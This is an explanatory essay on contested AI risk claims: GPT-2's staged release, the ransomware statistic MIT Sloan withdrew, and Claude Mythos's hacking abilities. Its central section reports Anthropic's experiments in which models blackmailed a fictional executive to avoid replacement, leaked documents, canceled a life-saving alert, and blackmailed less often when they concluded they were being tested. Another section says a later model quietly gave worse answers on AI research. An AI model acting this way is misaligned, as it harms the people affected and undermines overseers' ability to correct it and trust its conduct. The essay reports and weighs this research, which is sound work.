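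Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* that people rely on written language far more than on photographs, so general suspicion of text would do much more harm. He worried less about brilliant fake articles than about astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. During a dispute over US internet rules, someone had filed huge numbers of fake public comments, which were exposed by their nearly identical wording. A model like GPT-2 could word each one differently. He added that fake news mostly had to repeat its headline, so it did not need to be convincing or even consistent.

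Zelikman defended OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, mainly as a rehearsal on a low-stakes case. He thought a working copy would probably appear within a few months whatever OpenAI did. Under the heading "Legislation Needs Hype", he said that he might have favored a fixed delay if he had believed lawmakers would use it, but that refusing to release the model had more emotional force. He welcomed the drama that critics complained about, though as a way to get laws passed rather than to sell a product.

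Howard was sure that people would use the technology maliciously, but he had no settled view on whether OpenAI should release it. He estimated that copying GPT-2 would take 80 graphics processors for a month, or about $50,000, and perhaps twice that with trial and error. A foreign government trying to swing an election could easily afford $100,000, while small groups that might build defenses could not. Still, he expected that withholding the model would gain at least a couple of months, and he compared releasing such a tool without warning to publishing a security flaw before anyone can prepare for it.

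His estimate of the delay was somewhat cautious. By late August, Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, had helped publish an open copy. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for spotting their own output. OpenAI's later work partly undercut this claim, since its best detector was built on RoBERTa, a different model that does not generate text. But researchers still needed GPT-2's outputs to train the detector, and OpenAI had not published a large set of them until May.

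Other researchers gave mixed verdicts in the same article. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which OpenAI belonged to, called the staged release a useful experiment. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it achieved little because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had staged the release of its own text generator, applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

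### Whether the feared misuse arrived

A few skeptics predicted in 2019 that easily produced text would matter less than OpenAI feared, even if the models improved. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, argued that the most damaging fake news comes from political extremists and trolls and works by triggering hatred over subjects like immigration. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Could ‘fake text’ be the next global political threat?* (2019), he said that simply being able to produce false text at scale was "not likely to affect most forms of disinformation". If the people spreading disinformation never lacked writers, a machine that writes does not remove their main obstacle. The technical report gives a similar reason for doubt about spam. Large platforms catch much of it by looking at an account's internet address, timing and connections, and these clues remain even when the text is perfect.

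A later experiment gives Benkler some support. In Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2021), *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, people read news stories on immigration, some from real outlets and some that GPT-2 had generated from the real ones. None of the stories changed readers' views on the subject, and people who had read text that seemed credible were no easier to persuade. The experiment used only a few stories on one divisive subject, where most people have already made up their minds, so it is weak evidence about fraud or about a long campaign aimed at particular groups. All three researchers had also co-written OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, and Miles Brundage had helped write the original warning.

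At least one misuse on OpenAI's 2019 list, automated abusive content, did occur, though with a later model. In June 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model, on millions of posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan. He then let the model post there without telling other users that it was a machine. The forum was already full of such material, so the episode shows that the misuse was possible but is weak evidence of how much harm it does.

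OpenAI has since become less worried about mass persuasion, or at least less inclined to test for it before release. In April 2025 it revised the framework it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. Fortune reported that the new version no longer treats mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the change came amid other moves that had alarmed safety experts, including a cut in the time and resources for safety testing. The revision could mean that the harm was smaller than OpenAI had feared, or that the company wanted fewer obstacles to release. A policy change doesn't measure how much spam, fraud or propaganda language models now produce, or how many people that material harms.

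### False alarm, fair precaution or early warning

The label "false alarm" is largely right about GPT-2 itself. Withholding the full model may help explain why OpenAI saw no misuse before November 2019, but it can't explain the lack of disaster afterwards, when anyone could download it. In a 2025 post on safety, OpenAI itself said it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a version of the passage with "disproportionate" instead of "outsized" in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. OpenAI said it had been cautious because it once expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden leap, which made it worth practicing on weak systems.

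Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, accused it of rewriting history. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he wrote on X that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden leap, and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time. The 2019 announcement mostly supports him, since it is about fake news and spam and does not mention a leap. But the idea of practice dates back to at least August 2019, when Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

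OpenAI's later verdict also deserves somewhat less weight because by 2025 the company released powerful models often and had an interest in describing past caution as excessive. Brundage feared that the post set up a burden of proof under which a company keeps releasing models unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. In Nolan's account, however, Brundage bases his defense on how OpenAI handled the release and does not point to any serious harm done with GPT-2.

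There is a stronger case that the delay itself was a reasonable precaution. It lasted nine months and produced research that OpenAI had lacked at the start. It also slowed outside researchers somewhat, denied small groups a tool they could not afford to build, and set an example of secrecy that the EFF feared other labs would follow. Most of these harms were modest and temporary, and a small chance of preventing large-scale fraud or propaganda could justify them. The decision looks worse on effectiveness, because the delay offered little protection against a well-funded government. OpenAI's greatest fault was in how it announced the decision. It gave reporters access and listed dangers but offered almost no evidence.

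A third view is that the warning was right about the technology but too early for GPT-2. Solaiman and her co-authors came close to saying this in 2019. They thought GPT-2 still needed too much human supervision to produce convincing messages, and that the larger threat would come when someone offered an easy public interface for producing text at scale, though they could not predict when. Clark, by then at Anthropic, returned to the question in Clark (2024), *Import AI 375*, where he joked about "wild-eyed technologists" who had made very confident claims. In a passage quoted in Willison (2024), *GPT-2 five years later*, he wrote that harms that people predict from a good understanding of the technology do arrive "at some point", but that he and others had a poor record of predicting their timing, scale and severity.

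This view fits the evidence better than calling the whole episode a mistake, but people can always defend a forecast as early if it gave no date or scale. OpenAI deserves some credit for naming particular kinds of misuse, which people could look for. But it did not say how much of each to expect or by when, so the wider forecast could never have clearly failed.

Clark wrote that when people use imagined future risks to justify present policy, getting the timing and severity of those risks wrong is a big problem. He warned that governments rarely give back the powers they acquire, so the public should be very careful about granting them. He still stood by a more modest recommendation from the 2019 announcement, that governments should monitor how AI spreads through society and measure how capable it is becoming.

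## Disputed experiments and withdrawn figures

Two pieces of research on the dangers of AI drew wide coverage and heavy criticism in 2025. Anthropic reported that, in its experiments, language models from several companies had blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid shutdown. It has not withdrawn the research, and the dispute is about what the experiments mean. A working paper from MIT's business school, MIT Sloan, and the company Safe Security attributed about 80% of ransomware attacks to criminals who use AI. In these attacks, criminals lock an organization's files and demand payment. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after security researchers criticized it.

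### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic first reported the behavior in May 2025, in the system card (a document describing safety tests) for its new model Claude Opus 4. On 20 June it published a larger study under the name "agentic misalignment", in which it tested whether agents, models that can take actions such as sending emails, would act against the organization they worked for.

The researchers gave each model control of an email account at an invented company and, in one version, the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The model could learn from the emails that an executive named Kyle Johnson planned to replace it and was having an affair. In some versions, according to the legal institute LawAI, other employees had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind. One Claude model then warned him that if he went ahead, "all relevant parties" would receive documentation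 of the affair.

Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone. *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*, a summary on the education site DeepLearning.AI, says the scoring relied partly on software that checked who each message went to and searched it for threatening words. The table combines figures from that summary, Fortune (2025), Newstex's *AI models resort to blackmail when threatened* and eWeek's *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be*.

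| Situation | Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement by a system with conflicting goals | Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| Same | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% |
| Same | GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| Same | DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| Replacement, but no conflict of goals | Claude Opus 4 | 86% |
| Model concludes that the situation is real | Claude Opus 4 | 55.1% |
| Model concludes that it is in a test | Claude Opus 4 | 6.5% |

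The study covered 16 models, and these are among the worst results. VentureBeat's *Anthropic study* gives blackmail rates of 65% to 96% for the major companies' leading models. OpenAI's o3 was not part of the main comparison, and in an adjusted version of the test it blackmailed only 9% of the time, according to iAfrica. The models did almost nothing harmful when they faced no threat of replacement and no conflict of goals. An explicit instruction not to blackmail lowered the rate, but not to zero.

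For the last two rows of the table, the researchers sorted the runs by whether Claude had concluded it was being tested. They did not assign these beliefs to the model, so whatever made a run look like a test may also have made blackmail less likely. It would be a problem for safety testing if suspecting a test made a model behave better, but this comparison does not establish that it does.

In one other scenario, models leaked confidential documents to a rival company, and in another they canceled an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life. Anthropic itself called the setup for the lethal scenario "extremely contrived".

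### Two hundred prompts

About a year later, David Sacks called the study irresponsible in an interview covered in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*. He said the researchers "had to iterate on the prompt over 200 times" to get a headline-grabbing result, and argued that the setup made blackmail "the only logical result". He added that nobody had since seen the behavior "in the wild".

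His number probably goes back to Aengus Lynch, one of the study's co-authors. In a post reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch wrote that he had gone through "hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude". "Over 200" is compatible with "hundreds", though Lynch gave no exact count. He also explained that, along the way, the team had made the chief executive unreachable, made the employees' objections fail, and set an imminent deadline, all to "funnel models toward seeing harmful actions as their only option".

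Anthropic had disclosed the narrow choice as well. *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, a critical press analysis from August 2025, quotes the system card, where Anthropic wrote that Claude could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. According to *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*, the researchers noted that a real workplace would offer many other options. So Sacks's main facts came from the researchers' own account.

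Those 200 attempts would discredit the result if the researchers had seen blackmail once and reported that one run. Suppose a model wrote a blackmail email at random in 1% of runs, whatever the prompt. Two hundred attempts would produce about two such emails. If the researchers then ran either of those prompts another 100 times, they would get about one more, far fewer than 96. Trial and error can produce a very unusual prompt, but it can't produce a high rate in fresh runs unless the prompt has that effect.

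Lynch also reported that prompts the team had tuned on Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked unchanged on models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Mowshowitz rightly gives this a lot of weight, because it makes a quirk of one model an unlikely explanation.

Sacks had a stronger case when he said that the model was responding to its instructions. One line in the prompt told it to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and critics read this as a hint to protect itself. Lynch replied that the blackmail persisted without the line. The blogger nostalgebraist, who had called the study "deeply, offensively unserious work", then wrote more realistic versions of the scenario and was surprised to find that Opus 4 "still very often misbehaves strategically to preserve itself". In these versions it hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it did leak news of the affair to other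 employees. When nostalgebraist deleted the disputed line from one version, the self-preservation disappeared.

This supports Sacks's view that wording drives the behavior, but it is less reassuring than he makes it sound. The line doesn't mention blackmail or any other wrongdoing, and a business could easily write something similar without expecting trouble.

His claim that blackmail was the only logical result is wrong, because the model could always accept its replacement. Blackmail follows logically only for an agent that puts its goal above the harm to Kyle, and the researchers wanted to know whether the models would do that. The models often acknowledged the ethical problem in their written reasoning before going ahead with the blackmail.

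The lack of real cases of blackmail is harder to weigh. In 2025, Lynch attributed it to the limits companies put on their agents, many of which could read emails but not send them, or needed a person's approval to act. If that is right, the restrictions worked, and the absence of blackmail is little evidence of what the models would do without them. But this explanation would fit almost any lack of evidence, and it gets weaker as companies give agents more freedom.

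Some evidence supports Sacks's suspicion that Anthropic wanted headlines. A member of the company's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A wish for vivid results may explain why the team kept working on a blackmail scenario, but it doesn't make the measured rates wrong.

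Nirit Weiss-Blatt objects mainly to how others have retold the study. In *The AI Doc*, a documentary she reviewed, the director asks whether anyone taught the model to blackmail. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, replies, "No, it learned to do that on its own." Weiss-Blatt calls this misleading because it leaves out the pressure on the model and the hundreds of prompts. She is right that viewers needed to know about both, but her claim that the researchers "explicitly ensured it would be the default" blurs an important difference. They made blackmail the model's only way to save itself, but they didn't train it or tell it to blackmail.

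### What a constructed test can show

A test like this can show that a behavior is possible. Companies had trained these models to be helpful and harmless, and the models still threatened a person in at least one situation. The test can't show how often this happens in use, because that also depends on how often such situations arise, which the experiment didn't measure. If one deployment in a million resembles Kyle's company, the measured 96% rate would mean about one blackmail email per million deployments. If one in a thousand does, it would mean about one per thousand.

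*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the study by arguing that the point was never to show typical behavior. It suggests measuring how long it takes people to provoke a given behavior, as a guide to how likely that behavior is in practice. On that view, the need for hundreds of prompts is itself a useful finding. A behavior that takes a skilled team hundreds of attempts is less of a worry for ordinary users than one that appears on the first try, though it may still matter if someone sets out to cause it.

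The best scholarly criticism came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those projects produced anecdotes such as that of a chimpanzee who saw a swan and signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it. Summerfield and colleagues include the blackmail test among their examples of scheming research. They think the field relies too much on anecdotes, uses too few control conditions, and describes models too freely in terms of human motives.

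They also separate capability, whether a system can do something, from propensity, whether it tends to. The blackmail study gives some evidence of propensity, since nobody asked for blackmail, but only under conditions its designers had tuned to produce it. The study did include controls, and the behavior declined when the researchers removed the threat and the conflict of goals, which a collection of anecdotes could not have shown.

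The scenario may still have contained prompts of the kind Terrace found. In a passage Willison quotes, the study acknowledged a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's rule that a gun on the wall in the first act must go off later. A model trained on many stories may use an email about an affair simply because the email appears in the scenario.

The Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human* (2026) argues that safety researchers have an incentive to find danger. It compares them to doctoral students who must find a significant correlation or have wasted their time, and says that a finding of no danger would never make the front page. This is a reason not to treat published experiments as a fair sample of how models behave. It is a weaker objection to a particular result that outsiders can rerun, as nostalgebraist did.

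### What later work found

In May 2026, Anthropic published an explanation of the behavior, *Teaching Claude Why*. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such conduct and concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of chats, with no examples of a model using tools to act by itself. In the unfamiliar setting, Claude fell back on patterns from the text it had first learned from. It treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

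This explanation gives considerable support to critics who said that the model was playing a part. However, a model that acts out the role of a fictional villain while it controls a real email account can still do damage. The explanation also does not fit well with the finding that Claude blackmailed more often when it had concluded that the situation was real.

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to fix the problem by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well. Across three tests, including the blackmail scenario, misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate dropped to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked at least as well. The same training also improved Claude's behavior in a broader safety assessment.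 Training on advice about other people's dilemmas should hardly have helped if the blackmail test had captured only a reaction to one bizarre prompt.

*Teaching Claude why*, an Anthropic post excerpted by skybrian, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail on this test. This is the clearest refutation of Sacks's "only logical result" claim, because the newer models face the same choice and don't blackmail.

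Neither a score of 96% nor a score of zero predicts how a model will behave in use. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on scenarios much like the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Newer models' training data may also include accounts of the study, so Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose initial training predated its publication. They write that they cannot rule out situations in which Claude would still take harmful action.

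*Narration-of-Thought* (2026), an outside paper on a method for guiding models' ethical reasoning, reports the same difficulty. It recreated the blackmail and espionage scenarios with newer models from several companies, but the models mostly refused to do harm, so the method had nothing to improve. The paper concludes that a real test will need harder and less public scenarios.

### The ransomware figure

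*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, dated 10 April 2025) stated that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". The exact figure was 80.83%, or 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks. Two of the paper's four authors belonged to MIT Sloan's cybersecurity program and two worked for Safe Security.

The authors reached their figure by labeling certain gangs "AI-enabled" and counting every attack by those gangs as AI-driven, whether or not AI had played any part in it. By this method, if a gang had once asked a chatbot to polish a phishing email, all its attacks that year would count as AI-driven.

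The paper's tables show a second problem. One lists ten "AI-associated" gangs, whose attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. Eight of them account for the 2,272 attacks in the headline figure, and the other two, Play and Medusa, account for the remaining 539. The percentage therefore seems to be the eight gangs' share of the ten gangs' attacks, with every other ransomware group left out of the total. Since the paper labels all ten gangs AI-associated, counting all of them would have given 100%.

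The labels were doubtful too. Removing only LockBit, the largest gang, with 815 attacks, would lower the figure from 81% to 52%. The paper cited advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, as evidence about several groups, but Gooding (2025) pointed out in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of them mentions AI. The paper also described WannaCry and NotPetya as "AI-powered self-propagating attacks", although both date from 2017, years before today's chatbots.

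Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of these gangs, said the paper's labels were untrue and that it offered no evidence for them. Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware* quotes his complaint that the paper even covered Emotet, malware he said had not existed for many years. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known security expert, said he burst out laughing at the title and laughed harder at the methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*.

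MIT Sloan took the paper down. It also retitled a blog post originally called "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

The security and technology press covered the withdrawal. Beaumont thought the paper resembled marketing, and critics cited by Techzine worried that such work damages trust in cybersecurity research. *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, quoted Beaumont as saying that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". These critics objected to an exaggerated claim about present-day crime, and their case did not depend on any view about human extinction.

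Withdrawing the 80% figure leaves the true share unknown, but Beaumont argues that it is close to zero. This argument relies on separate evidence from people who respond to attacks, who mostly find stolen passwords and devices without security updates. That is good evidence about how attackers got in up to late 2025, but weaker evidence about whether they used AI to write code or choose targets.

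### How both stories reached the public

Critics who call both cases debunked can reply that most people saw only the headlines, which presented both as fact, and never saw the caveats. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, assured readers that the ransomware statistic "isn't theoretical". Rosenquist (2025) stated it without qualification in the title *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks*.

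Coverage of the blackmail study was often no more careful. eWeek's headline described what "all AI models" will do. Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat* turned the test into a general warning about chatbots. Nolan (2025) explained in the article that the test was fictional, but the headline, *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, suggested a real engineer. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) shows that a more accurate headline was not hard to write.

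This reply is correct about the retellings. As a report of what happens in offices, "AI models blackmail people to avoid shutdown" is as unfounded as the ransomware claim. It is also harder to correct, because it has no single author who could withdraw it. But the experiment itself stands, with its limits stated and its scenario available for others to try. The ransomware paper's own summary included the false claim, and without that figure the paper had no other measurement of how often attackers used AI. When someone asked in an online forum, "Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?", the answer was "Not debunked", with a warning about the extreme conditions.

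Sacks was responding to an inaccurate account of the experiment. Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, had said of the tested models that "every single one of them went outside of their credentials and permissions" and got into systems they had no right to enter. But in the blackmail scenario, the researchers had given the models access to the emails. Sacks could have described the experiment accurately, but he dismissed it along with her account.

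## GPT-2 as the precedent in the disputes of 2026

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, many critics compared the decision with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 seven years earlier. The comparison implied predictions about the new model, and within a few months outsiders had enough evidence to check them.

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April. It said AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that Mythos had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model only to selected organizations, so that they could repair their own software. Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom were among the first partners in this program, Project Glasswing, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Participants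 received $100 million in credits for using the model. Mythos's hacking skill came from general improvements rather than special training, which suggests that rival companies could reach the same level without aiming for it.

### Who brought up GPT-2

People compared Anthropic's new warning to the GPT-2 episode almost immediately. By 8 April surprisetalk (2026), a user of the programmers' forum Hacker News, had reposted a 2019 Slate article as *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*. One commenter wanted someone to compile all these "classic OpenAI moments", and listed GPT-2, an early image generator and rumors that OpenAI had secretly achieved human-level AI. All of these examples involved OpenAI, although the new warning came from Anthropic. The commenter loved OpenAI's coding assistant but was tired of the exaggeration.

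*Mythical monster* (2026), an article in The Economist, opened with Dario Amodei's part in both decisions. It observed that far more powerful models had followed GPT-2 "without unleashing Armageddon", but allowed that Amodei might be right this time. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* likewise recalled that the industry had rolled its eyes in 2019, but said that Anthropic now had real evidence in the thousands of flaws Mythos had found. The count was Anthropic's own at that stage.

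Brian Phillips was less generous in The Ringer on 6 May. *The AI Mythos* (Naureckas, 2026) quotes his article at length and with approval. Phillips called "too dangerous to release" a "move the industry has pulled before" and made the familiar argument that frightening claims advertise a product's power. He added that customers who believe in that power forgive faults they otherwise wouldn't, and gave the example of Google's AI search, which told people to put glue on pizza. He thought the Mythos announcement might make people wary of Anthropic, but that it also made the model "seem like a huge deal".

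This explains why Anthropic might have welcomed the attention. But it would explain the announcement equally well whether or not Mythos was powerful, so it is not evidence either way.

BBC Future also recalled GPT-2. Ingram cites David Sacks as a recent example of someone making the "crying wolf" charge, though Sacks allowed that the threat might be real. Ingram adds that nearly everyone who uses the fable leaves out its ending, in which a wolf does come and the villagers lose their sheep.

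Jones was still using the phrase in October, by then to argue against predictions of human extinction. His list of failed predictions mixes warnings with boasts, such as Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years and Elon Musk's promise that a man would walk on Mars within ten years. These examples show that technology executives exaggerate, but they are little help in judging a claim about flaws in particular software.

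### Critics who relied on other arguments

Several well-known critics did not cite GPT-2 against Mythos in April. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated the announcement as marketing, but he could not easily cite the precedent because his own company had set it.

In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus guessed that Mythos was "probably not as bad as they say". He quoted a friend in cybersecurity who complained that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate it, much as critics had complained about GPT-2. But he also credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint" and worried that OpenAI or xAI might show less. He concluded that governments should oversee what companies release, whether or not Mythos was as scary as it sounded. The explicit comparison to GPT-2 came from a reader, who asked in the comments if anyone remembered OpenAI saying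 something similar about that model.

*Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, gave a detailed technical response to a *New York Times* column in which Thomas Friedman had called the decision to withhold Mythos a "terrifying warning sign". Newport pointed out that language models had been able to attack software for years. In research from 2024, GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known flaws it was given, while its predecessor exploited almost none. Anthropic had already reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws. Newport had met people who thought the skill had emerged unexpectedly in Mythos, and he was right to correct them on this point.

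However, an old skill can still improve enough to matter. Newport measured the improvement with a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, on which Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. He called the difference "solid incremental progress". The same scores mean that Mythos failed about half as often, on 16.9% of the test instead of 33.4%. Neither description shows how much more damage an attacker could do with Mythos, which depends on whether the newly solved tasks are the ones that used to stop attackers.

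Newport also cited evidence that small, cheap models could do the same work. The security expert Stanislav Fort tested eight existing models on a flaw Mythos had found in the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight detected it. The chief executive of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reported that small models had recovered "much of the same analysis" for the flaws Anthropic had highlighted.

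A reader commented under the article that both men were describing the same experiment, by Fort's company AISLE, so Newport had counted it twice. The reader also quoted AISLE's caveat that its researchers had given each model the faulty function, often with a hint about what to look for, whereas a real search starts from the whole program with no hints. AISLE called its results an upper bound on what these models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. It argued that a well-designed system would narrow the search in a similar way before using the model, but the reader said it had not demonstrated that step.

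To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one contains a serious flaw. A small model always recognizes the flaw, but it also wrongly flags 5% of sound functions. It scores 100% if researchers show it only the faulty function, but if they run it on the whole program, it also flags about 500 sound functions, and somebody has to check them all.

Newport also collected a criticism that was narrower and harder to answer. Philo Groves noticed that Mythos's attack on Firefox worked only with certain common security features disabled, and that it built on earlier discoveries by Opus. The demonstration therefore made the danger to an ordinary Firefox user look greater than it was.

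Newport suggested that Mythos might be a version of Opus 4.6 tuned to do better on a few benchmarks. He advised readers to "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone independent had checked them. His case consisted of claims about Mythos that later tests could check, and it did not depend on anything that happened in 2019.

### What outside testers found

The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos independently and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the testers estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in three of its ten attempts. It completed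 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

The test conditions favored the attacker. The testers had given Mythos access to the network and told it to attack, the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The testers concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended systems, but they could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

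Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) reviewed all the public evidence the research group could find. It distinguished between finding a flaw and developing an exploit, which is a working way to use a known flaw. An attacker needs both, and Anthropic had claimed a leap in both.

On an index combining about fifteen exploit benchmarks, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. One of the tests that contributed most to the jump was Anthropic's own, but another was the AI Security Institute's set of simulated attacks. In the institute's first report, Mythos failed a simulation involving industrial systems. The stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners later completed it in three of ten attempts, and no other model has completed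 it.

Some skeptics had argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on many tests and had come out without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that the models appeared to match because some testers had used an early version of Mythos, much weaker than the one the partners received, and because many of the tests had become too easy to separate the best models.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws on public record rose to 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Project Glasswing had paid for extensive searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had already used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it did better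 than the earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos equal to elite security researchers, although Mythos found no new kinds of flaw. That rating does not show how much Mythos had improved on its predecessors.

Newport was therefore largely right that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, but wrong to suggest that Mythos might be little more than Opus with better test scores, because Mythos's clearest advance was in exploiting flaws. Epoch AI also thought Mythos raised fewer false alarms than earlier models, which saves people a lot of checking. AISLE's experiment could not have measured this advantage if it showed the small models only faulty code.

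Epoch AI concluded that the capabilities were not just "hype". If Anthropic released them widely, people would probably have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

### The administration changes its tone

The Trump administration had treated warnings about AI as exaggerated. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring companies to test their models and share the results with the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later removed the word "safety" from the name of a center in his department and promised that its standards would no longer limit innovators. Mythos changed the administration's behavior within weeks. Platformer reported that officials were discussing a formal government review of new models before release. A year after Lutnick renamed the center, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it early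 access to their models.

The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120, mainly on security grounds. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency was using the model to look for flaws in Microsoft's products.

Sales talk can mislead officials too, so their alarm is weaker evidence than a test result. But these officials had reasons to be skeptical of Anthropic's sales talk. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract and was trying to have the company designated a "supply chain risk". The NSA could also try the model for itself. Platformer's columnist, who welcomed the change, discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

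### Release, suspension and the "second time"

On 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Fable 5 had extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 remained limited to vetted organizations.

Marcus saw the release as confirmation that the claims of danger had been a sales tactic. He had praised Anthropic's restraint in April, but now he wrote that the company had "tacked some guardrails on" and had played the media "like a fiddle", and he compared the sequence of events with GPT-2. He also reminded readers that he had told them not to panic and that the world had not ended.

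It had not, but only selected organizations had been able to use Mythos during those two months, so their experience could not show what would have happened if everyone had had it. The release in June did not answer that question either, because Anthropic had restricted Fable's use for hacking. In November 2019, by contrast, OpenAI published the complete GPT-2 for anyone to download.

The safeguards also had real effects on users. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable refuses requests related to biology, chemistry and cybersecurity or passes them to a less capable model. At first it also gave worse answers on research into advanced AI without telling the user. The policy analyst Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile", and Anthropic soon agreed to notify users. Anthropic would have had little reason to annoy its customers this much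 if it had only wanted to appear cautious.

On the day of the release, someone reposted Shibuya's article on GPT-2 to Hacker News. One commenter reversed the usual comparison, arguing that caution had been fair in 2019 because nobody knew what fluent machine-written text would do. By 2026 people understood language models much better, so it was fairer to call the warning about Mythos a marketing gimmick. The weak point in this argument is that years of experience with text generators are little help in judging a model that can develop exploits. Another user asked what a company could publish that people would accept as a genuine warning, and a third thought publishing such a warning was almost impossible.

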